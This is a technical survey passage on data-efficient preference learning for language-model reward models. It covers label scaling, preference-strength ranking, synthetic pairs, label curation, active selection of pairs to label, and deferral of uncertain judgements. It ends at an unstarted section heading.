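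How researchers collect labels also matters. Asghari and colleagues kept updating both the reward model and the language model as labels arrived. With fewer than 20,000 labels from a simulated annotator, their method matched ordinary training on 200,000. They project that with one million labels it would match ordinary training on a billion, but that projection goes far beyond their data. Part of the gain came from choosing informative pairs to label, which the next section covers.

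### Would the law hold for people?

Nobody has yet tested the √log M law with human labels. The gold model shares the limits of the previous section's simulated teachers, since it has one fixed reward function and its errors always match the learner's assumptions. People disagree with one another, and they may share biases that more labels would only reinforce.

*WorldPM* (2025) trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million preferences from public forums. The models got steadily better at detecting deceptive features of an answer as the amount of data increased. They showed no such trend on tests of subjective preferences, which came from a limited number of people or AI models. Additional data may therefore help less when labels mainly reflect taste than when the goal is to detect errors.

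The experiments also leave out policy training, which is a harder test for a reward model than best-of-N selection. The researchers list it as future work. They also examined the gold scores for four of the test prompts and found that the distributions were not quite normal, each with a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones.

### Why this doesn't contradict the square-root rate

The theory section showed that errors in estimated rewards shrink with the square root of the number of comparisons, which is much faster than √log M grows. The square-root rate describes how accurately the learner knows the rewards, while the new √log M law describes how good a response it can find.

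Both appear in the proof for noisy labels. In the simplest case, every compared response is a suitable answer to the prompt. With 300,000 comparisons, each of 774 responses is compared 773 times, and the standard error of its share of wins is at most 1.8 percentage points. With 3,000 comparisons, each of 77 responses is compared 76 times, and the standard error is at most 5.7 points. The error is about three times as large because each response has about a tenth as many comparisons. But the best of 77 responses is 2.4σ above average and the best of 774 is 3.2σ, so the best reward available falls by only about a quarter. Learning is fast in both cases, and the gain grows slowly because exceptional responses are rare.

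The two theories also make opposite assumptions about how labels generalize. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, a label for one pair helps predict the reward of every response with those features. In Aouad and colleagues' model, a label gives no information about responses outside the comparison. If that were literally true, their reward models would not have improved in the experiment, because all the test responses were new. The researchers treat p as a rough stand-in for generalization across prompts. So the close fit is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the mechanism in the proof.

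### Learning from the strength of a preference

If more labels of the same kind bring slowly diminishing gains, a project with a small budget may do better to get more information from each label. An ordinary label records which response the annotator preferred but not how strongly. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) uses signs of preference strength, such as how quickly someone answered or how many annotators agreed.

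Their method, also called ResponseRank, sorts comparisons into small groups and ranks those in each group from the strongest preference to the weakest. It can group them by annotator, so that a slow reader's answers don't look like weak preferences. The method then trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger reward gaps. For two comparisons with gaps s₁ and s₂, where the first preference is stronger, the probability of the observed ranking is

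[exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1)] × [exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)].

The first factor is higher when the model gives the stronger preference the larger gap, and the second is the Bradley–Terry probability for the weaker preference. A gap of 2 for the stronger preference and 1 for the weaker gives a probability of 49%, while swapping the gaps gives 22%. The plain Bradley–Terry loss is the same either way. If a group contains only one comparison, ResponseRank reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, so researchers can mix comparisons with and without information about strength.

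In simulations with artificial response times, the method matched Bradley–Terry training using 61–83% of the data. The researchers then tested it on MultiPref, a dataset with 5,323 prompts in which four people judged each pair of responses. They trained reward models on 30 random splits of the data and tested them on RewardBench 2.

| Sign of strength | Result compared with Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|
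| Agreement among four annotators | 3.0 points higher; about 30% fewer pairs for the same score |
| Annotator's own rating, "slight" or "clear" | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Response time | Poor performance |

Response time may have failed because annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge several categories and give reasons, so the time they took reflected more than the difficulty of the choice. Response time could still work in a simpler task. The weak result for stated strength is disappointing, since these ratings are easy to collect. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that people's ratings are noisy, and that the method could use only comparisons with different ratings.

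The 30% saving is in pairs, not answers. If 1,000 ordinary pairs are enough without information about preference strength, 700 pairs with four annotators each would require 2,800 answers. The method reduces cost if a project already collects several opinions per pair, but probably not if it has to buy them. ResponseRank also discards ties, although Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that ties could be evidence of small reward gaps.

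### Making synthetic pairs

In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) enlarge a small dataset without collecting more preference labels. Their method, LENS, starts with the embeddings (lists of numbers) that a language model uses to represent the preferred and rejected responses. A small neural network compresses each embedding, in practice to 16 numbers. LENS adds a little random noise to these numbers and expands them into new embeddings. It then pairs variants of preferred responses with variants of rejected ones and trains a reward model on the original and synthetic pairs.

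The researchers started with 1,000 labelled pairs from each of two datasets, HH-RLHF (chatbot conversations) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). The text-based method used a language model to write new responses and an existing reward model to label them. The table gives the gold reward for best-of-16 selection.

| Dataset and method | Original pairs | 2× data | 4× data | 8× data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
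| HH-RLHF, LENS | 1.43 | 1.86 | 1.94 | 2.20 |
| HH-RLHF, text-based | 1.49 | 1.57 | 1.78 | 1.93 |
| TL;DR, LENS | 0.78 | 1.25 | 1.44 | 1.48 |
| TL;DR, text-based | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.23 |

LENS did better with twice the original data than the text-based method did with four times the original data. Generating the pairs for the 8× HH-RLHF dataset took LENS 0.2 hours, compared with 3.6 hours for the text-based method. With only 100 original pairs, fourfold augmentation raised the gold reward from 0.68 to 0.93, and it still helped with 50,000 original pairs.

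Synthetic pairs contain no new judgements, so the gain must come from the assumption that small changes to a response preserve the preference. Tao and colleagues prove that the reward gap of a synthetic pair is at least the original gap minus allowances for the added noise and for errors in reconstructing the embedding. The method is therefore safest for clear preferences, because the noise could reverse the true order of near-ties. Results also depend on how the noise is generated. Adding it directly to the embeddings gave 1.46 at 8× on HH-RLHF, almost no improvement, and sampling from a simple normal distribution lowered the result to 0.94. The method also can't add topics missing from the original data, so if none of the 1,000 pairs concerns legal advice, none of their variants will either.

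### Better labels instead of more

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, built a collection of 40 million preference pairs and found that more data alone helped little. In an early version with 16 million pairs, training on another 12 million unchecked pairs didn't beat the initial model. After checking and filtering, 1.8% of that early version, or about 290,000 pairs, was enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion.

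The pairs came from a collection that people and AI models had already checked over several rounds, and the 1.8% doesn't include that work. A project therefore wouldn't necessarily match the result by buying 290,000 labels.

In smaller experiments, checking the labels with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Another test started from a reward model that scored 71.0 and had the same annotators label three similar sets of data with different amounts of help.

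| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and on what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the test, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from basic annotation could be chance. The 3.2-point gain is much too large to be chance. But the full protocol required annotators to look up facts and have code run to check it, which takes longer than choosing the response that looks better. The advantage per hour of work is therefore smaller than the advantage per label.

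These results seem to conflict with the noisy-label experiment, in which a third of the labels changed and the reward models still improved with more data. Different kinds of label error probably explain the discrepancy. In that experiment, each label was drawn independently, and mistakes were most common when the two responses were almost equally good, so they did little harm and tended to cancel out. Labels in public datasets often come from AI models, which can make the same mistake repeatedly. If an AI judge consistently favors longer answers, adding more of its labels will only strengthen the reward model's bias toward length.

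## Experiments on choosing which language-model responses to label

Having a language model write sixteen responses to a prompt costs far less than having a person compare two of them. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, so a project that can afford one comparison per prompt has to choose which pair to label. Most experiments on this choice use the same loop. The language model writes several responses to each prompt in a batch, an acquisition rule picks some pairs, an annotator labels them, and the researchers update the model before the next batch. For comparison, a second run uses the same number of labels but picks its pairs at random. Relative to random selection, the reported reduction in labels ranges from sixfold to none.

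### Asking where the model is confident

In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) introduced the rule that later work tested. They trained language models with DPO, so the rule uses DPO's implied rewards. The model writes two responses to each prompt, and the rule picks the prompts with the largest gap between the two implied rewards. ADPO does the reverse, requesting labels when the gap is small. An optional first step keeps only the prompts for which the model's output is least predictable, as measured by entropy.

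The rule assumes that the model learns most when it is confidently wrong. DPO weights each labelled pair by the probability the model gave to the response the annotator rejected. If the model gives response A a 95% chance, the weight is 0.95 when the annotator picks B and 0.05 when the annotator picks A. A pair at 50% always has a weight of 0.5, so confident pairs get a higher average weight only if the model is wrong about them more than half the time. For a well-calibrated model, the average weight at 95% is only 0.095. The rule therefore makes most sense early in training, when the model's confidence is unreliable. Responses with a large implied reward gap may also differ more in content, which would make each update larger.

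Muldrew and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to complete film reviews positively and an 805-million-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 labelled the pairs of responses and judged the results. The table gives average win rates over nine runs, against the original model for reviews and against human-written summaries for posts.

| Task | Labels | Random | Largest gap | Entropy, then largest gap |
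|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% |
| Reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews | 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 128 | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 384 | 55% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

The methods barely differed at 128 labels, because the first batch was chosen before the model had learned any preferences. After that, the largest-gap rule led by one to six points. On summaries, it did as well with 256 labels as random selection did with 512. Muldrew and colleagues had hoped the rule would pick pairs on which the model was confidently wrong, and they found many such pairs among those it chose.

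### Asking about near-ties to train a reward model

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* takes nearly the opposite approach. The aim is to find the better response in every pair in a pool, so a pair needs more labels only while its order is in doubt. The paper's greedy rule picks the pair with the largest

remaining uncertainty = uncertainty in the gap − size of the estimated gap.

A pair with an estimated gap of 3 ± 4 scores 1, and one with a gap of 0.1 ± 2 scores 1.9, so this rule picks the second pair. A rule based only on the width of the range would pick the first. The score falls as the range narrows, so the rule doesn't keep selecting a near-tie forever.

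In the paper's example, each query tests one of 100 features, of which 99 have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule that equalizes uncertainty needs about 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels because it spreads its queries over all the features. The greedy rule needs about 100 + 1/0.1² = 200 because it soon stops querying the 99 features with a weight of 1.

The main guarantee applies to a second, more complicated algorithm, which decides how often to query each pair. The leading term in its label requirement is proportional to

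ρ* = the smallest achievable value of the largest ratio (variance of the estimated gap) / (true gap)²,

where the largest ratio is over all pairs and the variance is per label. The guarantee is instance-dependent, meaning that a pool of clear pairs needs fewer labels than a pool with many near-ties. Earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. The paper also proves a lower bound for any method. ρ* is at most about 7 times this bound if no true gap exceeds 4, but the factor rises to about 370 if gaps can reach 8.

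The proof requires annotators to answer all the selected queries a second time, because the error bound doesn't hold for queries chosen in response to earlier answers. The goal is also stricter than most projects need. A single pair with a gap of 0.01 can account for most of the labels required, even though ranking it wrongly would do almost no harm.

The language-model experiments used the greedy rule and recorded human labels from HH-RLHF. A frozen Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters turned each response into a list of features, and the researchers trained only a linear reward model on top, adding 50 labels at a time. Over 50 random splits of the data, the greedy rule gave higher accuracy on held-out pairs than random selection and four other rules. D-optimal design improved quickly at first and then slowed, while picking the smallest estimated gap started slowly but almost caught up.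 The greedy rule combines the strengths of both because its score accounts for both uncertainty and the size of the gap.

The researchers also used the reward models for best-of-8 selection on 1,000 new prompts, with two larger reward models as judges. They measured

relative improvement = (new rule's score − other rule's score) / (other rule's score − score of a random response).

The greedy rule did better than all five alternatives with both judges and at all three label budgets, but some of the confidence intervals included zero. This measure can also make a small gain look large. If an alternative beats a random response by 0.10 points and the greedy rule beats it by 0.12, the relative improvement is 20%.

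The score used to choose pairs has to include uncertainty about the gap. In a simulation with 60 clear pairs and 40 hard ones, the rule that picked pairs with the smallest estimated gap used most of its queries on the hard pairs. These all tested the same combination of features, so their labels gave little information about other combinations, and the rule did much worse than every other method.

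### Pairing a strong response with a weak one

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found the largest gains over random selection. They had 30 open-weight models from 12 families write a response to every prompt. An ensemble predicted the reward of each response and the uncertainty of that prediction. Each of their rules then chose one pair of responses to compare per prompt, whereas Muldrew and colleagues' rule chooses which prompts to label. An AI judge scored both responses from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the one with the higher average was labeled as preferred.

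The paper introduces two rules that look for large gaps in quality:

- **Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS)** draws two plausible sets of rewards, then takes the best response under one and the worst under the other.
- **DeltaUCB** picks the pair with the largest gap that is still plausible. Suppose response A has a predicted reward of 2 ± 0.5, B has −1 ± 0.5 and C has 0 ± 2. The gap between A and B could be as large as 4, but the gap between A and C could reach 4.5, so the rule picks A and C.

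The researchers used the labelled pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the gain in percentage points over the starting point before this training. The language-model column averages four benchmarks, and the reward-model column uses accuracy on RewardBench 2. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points in the language-model column and below 2 points in the reward-model column as noise.

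| How the pair is chosen | Responses judged per prompt | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two responses likely to be best (DTS) | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30 (MaxMin) | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| A large Qwen model against a small one (DeltaQwen) | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

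With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB, the language model did better than with 60,000 random pairs, so it needed at most a sixth of the labels. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to perform as well as they did with the full dataset without active selection.

DeltaQwen, in the last row, produced the best language model without using any labels, because it assumes that the large model's response is better. Much of the benefit of DRTS and DeltaUCB for DPO must therefore come from reliably pairing a good response with a poor one, which doesn't require an annotator. Annotation was more useful for the reward model, where DeltaQwen did far worse than random selection. DeltaQwen also lost much of its advantage when the researchers replaced DPO with two similar training methods, while DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best.

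DRTS's average lead over random selection came mostly from two benchmarks, with about 57% from AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares answers, and 27% from TruthfulQA. The leads in maths and in following precise instructions were two to three points each. DRTS saves labels but not computing, because a dataset of 10,000 pairs requires generating 300,000 responses, of which annotators see 20,000.

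### Choosing by uncertainty during training

Asghari and colleagues had a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters write 16 responses to each prompt. They attached 100 small networks to the reward model and chose the pair of responses on which the networks' predictions varied most. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the annotator. One prompt asked whether a passage about drinking water was positive or negative. The most informative pair was "positive" against "Neutral", and the least informative was "Positive." against "Positive sentiment."

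The tenfold saving described in the previous section is relative to offline training, in which every labelled response comes from the original language model. The researchers also tested a closer baseline, an online version that updates both models after each batch but picks two of the 16 responses at random. They report that selecting by uncertainty did better than this too. They credit online learning and selection with large gains each, and the tenfold figure combines the two. The saving also depends on a small positive constant added to the training signal, which kept performance from collapsing partway through.

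Human annotators often work through large batches, which makes frequent updates hard to arrange. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, therefore choose all the pairs before collecting any labels. They generate a large pool of responses and favour pairs that should most reduce the final policy's shortfall. In tests with film reviews and HH-RLHF, this improved on common selection rules for the same number of labels. A rule that considers only uncertainty also tends to put many similar prompts in a large batch. The method in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) addresses this by also favouring prompts unlike those already chosen.

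### Where random selection held its own

Oh and colleagues tested Muldrew and colleagues' two-step rule, which selects by entropy and then by the largest implied gap, on the newer models Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks were to give harmless answers, give helpful answers and follow general instructions. Each training run made 625 updates with 64 pairs each. The settings suggest that each labelled pair was used in four updates, which would mean about 10,000 labels per run.

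The AI judges were three open reward models (DeBERTa, Beaver and Skywork) and three versions of GPT-5. In each setting, the same judge was used to label the pairs and to measure the model's win rate against its starting version. The table counts how often each method had the higher average win rate over three runs.

| Task | Settings | Random ahead | Active selection ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers | 12 | 6 | 6 |
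| Helpful answers | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| General instructions | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection has little or no benefit. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but random selection tended to do better, especially with the strongest judges. It led in all six settings with a GPT-5 judge, by an average of 7.6 points. When full GPT-5 judged the 7-billion-parameter model, random selection produced a win rate of 54.7%, compared with 49.0% for active selection, which was no better than the model's starting version. Active selection also took about 20 times as long per cycle.

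Using seven standard benchmarks, the researchers found that a model's general ability could fall while its win rate rose. With DeBERTa, the weakest judge, and random selection, Qwen3-1.7B won 97.9% of harmlessness comparisons, but its benchmark accuracy fell by 5.3 points. With active selection, it won 96.7% and its accuracy fell by 2.1 points. Some runs with DeBERTa collapsed completely, and one model answered a question about the chemical naphthalene with a remark about an election.

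Active selection did seem to prevent collapse in Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task.

| Judge | Selection | Win rate | Change in benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | Random | 54.9% | −9.6 points |
| Beaver | Active | 75.9% | +0.1 points |
| DeBERTa | Random | 78.9% | −12.4 points |
| DeBERTa | Active | 97.4% | −0.4 points |

Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection reduces variation between runs when training is fragile. The evidence is weak because, judging by the spread of results under random selection, only one or two of the three random-selection runs with each judge seem to have collapsed. If every run had a one-in-three chance of collapse under either method, three active-selection runs would all avoid collapse about 30% of the time.

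The protection also didn't extend to general instructions. With Skywork as the judge, Gemma-2B lost more than nine points on average under both methods. With DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection. Across the 27 settings, average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six with random selection and three with active selection. None of these drops occurred with GPT-5 as the judge. That may be because GPT-5 is a better judge, but the researchers also used a lower learning rate with it to make training more stable.

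### Explaining the disagreement

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single comparison between them can identify a cause.

| Experiment | Pairs the rule favours | What the labels train | Source of responses | Labels | Annotator | Compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues | Large implied gaps | Policy | The model itself | 128–768 | GPT-4 | Up to 6 points ahead |
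| *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* | Uncertain near-ties | Linear reward model | Existing dataset | Added 50 at a time | People (recorded) | More accurate |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Large plausible gaps | Policy and reward model, separately | 30 models | About 60,000 in the main comparison | AI judge | Far ahead for the policy, less so for the reward model |
| Asghari and colleagues | Disagreement in the ensemble | Reward model, then policy | The model itself | About 20,000 in the main comparison | Simulated | Ahead |
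| Oh and colleagues | Large implied gaps | Policy | The model itself | About 10,000 | Six AI judges | No consistent gain |

A preference for large gaps can't by itself explain Oh and colleagues' negative result. Muldrew and colleagues succeeded with almost the same rule, and Melikidze and colleagues' best rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, also select for large gaps. One difference is that DRTS and DeltaUCB use a separate reward model with an estimate of its uncertainty, while the implied gap comes from the policy and has no such estimate. Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, so their result isn't evidence against near-tie rules or ensemble disagreement.

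Another explanation is that the selection rules that work for training a policy can differ from those that work for training a reward model. This has the best support because Melikidze and colleagues trained both on the same pairs. InfoMax was three points worse than random selection for the policy but about two points better for the reward model, which is close to the noise threshold. DeltaQwen was the best method for the policy and the worst for the reward model. DPO trains the policy to make the preferred response more likely, so it benefits when that response is clearly good. A reward model has to score many kinds of responses, and Melikidze and colleagues suggest that variety matters more there. However, DRTS and DeltaUCB helped with both.

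A large, varied pool of responses gives a selection rule a wider range of quality to choose from. If response quality is normally distributed, two random responses differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, while the best and worst of 30 differ by 4.1. Responses from 30 models probably also vary more than responses from one, and some will be better than anything the trained model would write. Oh and colleagues make the related argument that responses from the current model are already so relevant that a random pair is informative enough. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has varied the pool while keeping everything else the same. Muldrew and colleagues got their gains using responses from a single model, so a varied pool can't be essential.

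**The starting model.** Oh and colleagues also argue that modern models learn so much before preference training that little is left for selection to improve. This could explain why the rule worked on the older GPT-2 and Pythia models. But this limit can't apply to all modern models, because Melikidze and colleagues improved one with 8 billion parameters. Larger models might behave differently, but the largest model any of these researchers trained had 9 billion parameters.

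Muldrew and colleagues' largest-gap rule led random selection on film reviews by six points at 256 labels but by only two at 768. A lead like that could disappear well before 10,000 labels, and Oh and colleagues could have missed it because they compared only the final models. On summaries, however, the lead grew from one point at 256 labels to four at 512. The labeling budget may partly explain why the two studies' results differ, but these experiments can't confirm it.

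In Oh and colleagues' harmlessness experiments, the same judge labeled the responses and measured the win rate. Active selection had a higher average win rate than random selection for all three models when Beaver was the judge, but a lower one for all three when GPT-5-mini was. The researchers also used different learning rates and maximum lengths with these two judges, so the judge may not be the only cause. But Beaver and Skywork shared the same settings, and with Skywork, random selection had the higher average win rate for two of the three models. These reversals could come from the labels, the measurement or both.

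### Comparisons with human votes

The measure used to compare acquisition rules can matter as much as the rule itself. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* compares rules on about 50,000 recorded votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two chatbots' answers. Each reward model learned from 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 labels from an AI judge. The acquisition rule chose which pairs of answers the judge labelled. The researchers repeated this for 17 judges and 15 splits of the data.

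The researchers measured regret by comparing the policy implied by each learned reward with the policy implied by a reward fitted to a separate, larger set of human votes. They also measured how often each reward model predicted held-out votes.

| How the judge's pairs are chosen | Regret (× 10⁻³) | Accuracy on human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no new labels | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
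| Predictive entropy | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| D-optimal design | 2.45 | 58.2% |
| The paper's rule | 1.99 | 58.3% |

D-optimal design halved the regret of random selection but did not improve accuracy, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the benefit of choosing pairs this way. Predictive entropy, which favours pairs with predictions near 50%, did worse than adding no labels. The paper's own rule selects pairs that reveal human preferences rather than the judge's biases, and prioritises those that affect the policy. Its advantage over a version that ignored those biases was largest when there were few judge labels.

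Accuracy may be low partly because the reward models used only two features to represent human preferences. The experiment tests how to select AI labels to predict human votes, so it doesn't show how many human labels a project could save.

*Towards Optimality* comes closer, since its rule selected human labels, but people had made those judgements long before. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* also used recorded labels in its test with crowd workers, where active selection gave no advantage and no method predicted the answers well. Recorded labels also can't show whether annotators would have taken longer on the selected pairs than on random ones, or skipped more of them.

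## Reward models that decline to judge

A trained reward model has to score pairs that nobody has labelled, and it will get some wrong. Deferral passes the doubtful pairs to a person or a costlier model. It is a form of selective prediction, in which a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), traces the idea back to at least 1970.

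### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong verdict costs 1 and a deferral costs c. If the chance that A is better is p, choosing A has an expected cost of 1 − p and choosing B has an expected cost of p. The cheaper choice costs min(p, 1 − p), so deferring is better when

min(p, 1 − p) > c, or equivalently c < p < 1 − c.

This is Chow's rule, which dates from 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) uses c = 0.2 as an example. The model should then defer whenever p is between 20% and 80%, which under the Bradley–Terry model means a reward gap below about 1.4. At p = 70%, a verdict has an expected loss of 0.3, so deferring is better, with a loss of 0.2. At p = 90%, the expected loss of a verdict is 0.1, so the model should judge. If a human comparison costs $1, c = 0.2 means that a wrong verdict does $5 of damage. If a wrong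 verdict does only $2 of damage, c is 0.5 and deferring is never better than judging.

The rule assumes that p is correct. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are far off. An overconfident reward model, for example, will judge pairs that it should defer. The rule also assumes that whoever takes over is always right. If that person is wrong 10% of the time, the expected loss from a deferral is actually 0.3, and the range of p for deferring narrows to between 30% and 70%.

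### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of pairs that the model judges, and selective risk is its error rate on those pairs. A higher threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers the risk too. The risk–coverage curve plots this trade-off across all thresholds.

Suppose a model compares ten pairs, and its fifth, eighth and tenth most confident verdicts are wrong. If it judges only the top four, its coverage is 40% and its selective risk is zero. At 80% coverage the risk is 25%, and at full coverage it is 30%. A common summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve, which here is the average of the ten risks, or 0.13. If the three mistakes had been the three least confident verdicts, the area would be 0.06. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the area would be 0.30 on average.

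Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that good calibration doesn't guarantee a good curve. A model that reports 70% confidence on every pair and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't separate right choices from wrong ones. A model that reports 99% whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong is badly calibrated, yet a threshold between the two removes every mistake. Calibration matters for Chow's rule, which compares a probability with the penalty for abstaining, but the curve depends only on how confidence ranks the pairs.

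The area is a crude summary because it counts a confident mistake again at every coverage. With ten pairs, a mistake in the most confident verdict counts 29 times as much as one in the least confident. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that researchers shouldn't average selective risk over thresholds. A project that knows how many pairs its staff can check only needs the risk at the corresponding coverage. It should also choose its threshold before looking at the test results, as *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) did with its rule for passing on uncertain verdicts.

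### Deferring a fixed share of pairs

The right penalty for a wrong verdict is often hard to estimate. In *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank*, Ferrara, Pugnana and colleagues (2026) instead fix the share of pairs the model must judge and minimize its selective risk. They prove that the best rule is to defer the pairs with the highest chance of error, choosing at random among any exactly at the cut-off. If another rule judged a risky pair and deferred a safer one, swapping the two would lower the risk without changing coverage. Chow's rule defers pairs in the same order but sets the cut-off by the penalty for deferring relative to the penalty for an error.

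The method, BALToR, works with any trained ranking model. For each pair, it estimates the probabilities that the first item wins, the second wins, and the two tie, and defines risk as 1 minus the largest of these. For 80% coverage, it sets the risk threshold so that 80% of pairs in a separate calibration set fall below it, then defers new pairs above the threshold.

Entropy is a less reliable guide when there are three outcomes. Suppose one pair has chances of 50%, 49% and 1%, and another has 60%, 20% and 20%. The second has higher entropy (1.37 bits against 1.07), but the model is less likely to get it wrong.

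Ferrara and colleagues tested the method on collections of search results. The table gives results for three of these collections, using Bradley–Terry probabilities. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Dataset | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy on the 70% judged | Accuracy on the 30% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ2007 | 67.9% | 70.6% | 62% |
| Web-30k | 47.1% | 47.6% | 46% |
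| OHSUMED | 56.2% | 57.8% | 52% |

Coverage was within about 0.2 percentage points of the target. Deferring at random left accuracy about the same, and deferring by entropy gave erratic results. But the gains from BALToR are small for a rule that is optimal in theory. On Web-30k, the ranker was almost as accurate on the pairs it deferred as on those it judged. The theorem assumes the true risks are known, and these rankers estimated them poorly. About 72% of the judged pairs in MQ2007 seem to have been ties, so a ranker that always answered "tie" would have done slightly better.

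### Why a near-tie isn't worth deferring

A prediction near 50% can come from answer noise or from model uncertainty, and deferral mainly helps with model uncertainty. Suppose the aim is to predict what a typical annotator would prefer, and each deferral provides one annotator's choice. If the true chance that an annotator prefers A is p, that choice will differ from another annotator's with probability 2p(1 − p). The table compares this probability with the model's error for four invented pairs, each scored by an ensemble of four equally plausible reward models.

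| Pair | Predicted chance of A | Model's error | One annotator's error | Error removed by deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known near-tie | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Known mild preference | 70%, 70%, 70%, 70% | 30% | 42% | −12 points |
| Even split | 2%, 2%, 98%, 98% | 50% | 4% | 46 points |
| One dissenter | 2%, 98%, 98%, 98% | 26% | 4% | 22 points |

With c = 0.2, Chow's rule defers all four pairs because each average prediction is between 20% and 80%. Deferring reduces the error by more than c only for the even split and the pair with a dissenter. For the mild preference, deferring increases the error, because the model always picks the majority's choice while 30% of annotators don't. When the average prediction is 50%, deferring reduces the error by twice the model uncertainty, measured as the variance of the predicted chances.

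Misranking a near-tie also does little harm, but deferral can still be worthwhile if the new judge knows more than the annotators did. For example, ordinary annotators might split evenly on two pieces of code, while an expert could run both and find that one fails.

### How reward models estimate their uncertainty

*RewardUQ* compares four ways to estimate model uncertainty:

- **Ensemble of small heads.** Twenty small networks each predict a reward from the same language model's embedding of the answer. The uncertainty is the standard deviation of their predictions.
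- **Ensemble of adapters.** Eight sets of extra weights each adjust the language model itself, which takes more computing.
- **Dropout.** One model trained with DPO scores each answer 20 times, with different random parts of the embedding switched off.
- **Bayesian last layer.** The reward is a weighted sum of the embedding z, and the uncertainty is √(zᵀH⁻¹z). The matrix H adds up the feature differences in the training pairs, so the uncertainty is high for features that those pairs barely varied.

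Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so each head in an ensemble can add a different constant to all its scores. One head might score a pair 5 and 3 while another scores it 105 and 103. The standard deviation of their scores would then suggest high uncertainty, even though the heads agree completely about the pair. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty that keeps each head's rewards centred on zero.

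The researchers trained on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested on RewardBench. They counted a verdict as confident if the plausible ranges of the two rewards didn't overlap, and ranked the methods by

score = CT / [a + 0.2(1 − a)] − CF / [(1 − a) + 0.2a],

where a is accuracy, CT is the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and right, and CF is the share on which it is confident and wrong. With an accuracy of 80%, CT of 60% and CF of 5%, the score is 0.58. If this model deferred every pair on which it wasn't confident, its coverage would be 65% and its selective risk 7.7%.

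The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small heads on the UltraFeedback dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that leave the language model's embeddings fixed did much better when they started from a model already trained to predict rewards. Those starting models had learned from about 26 million preference pairs, so a project with few labels may gain more by starting from one than by refining its uncertainty estimates. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

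The average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was typically at most 10 percentage points. An error of that size matters at a threshold of 80%. If the true probability is 70%, a verdict has an expected loss of 0.3 instead of the intended maximum of 0.2.

### Passing uncertain pairs to a stronger model

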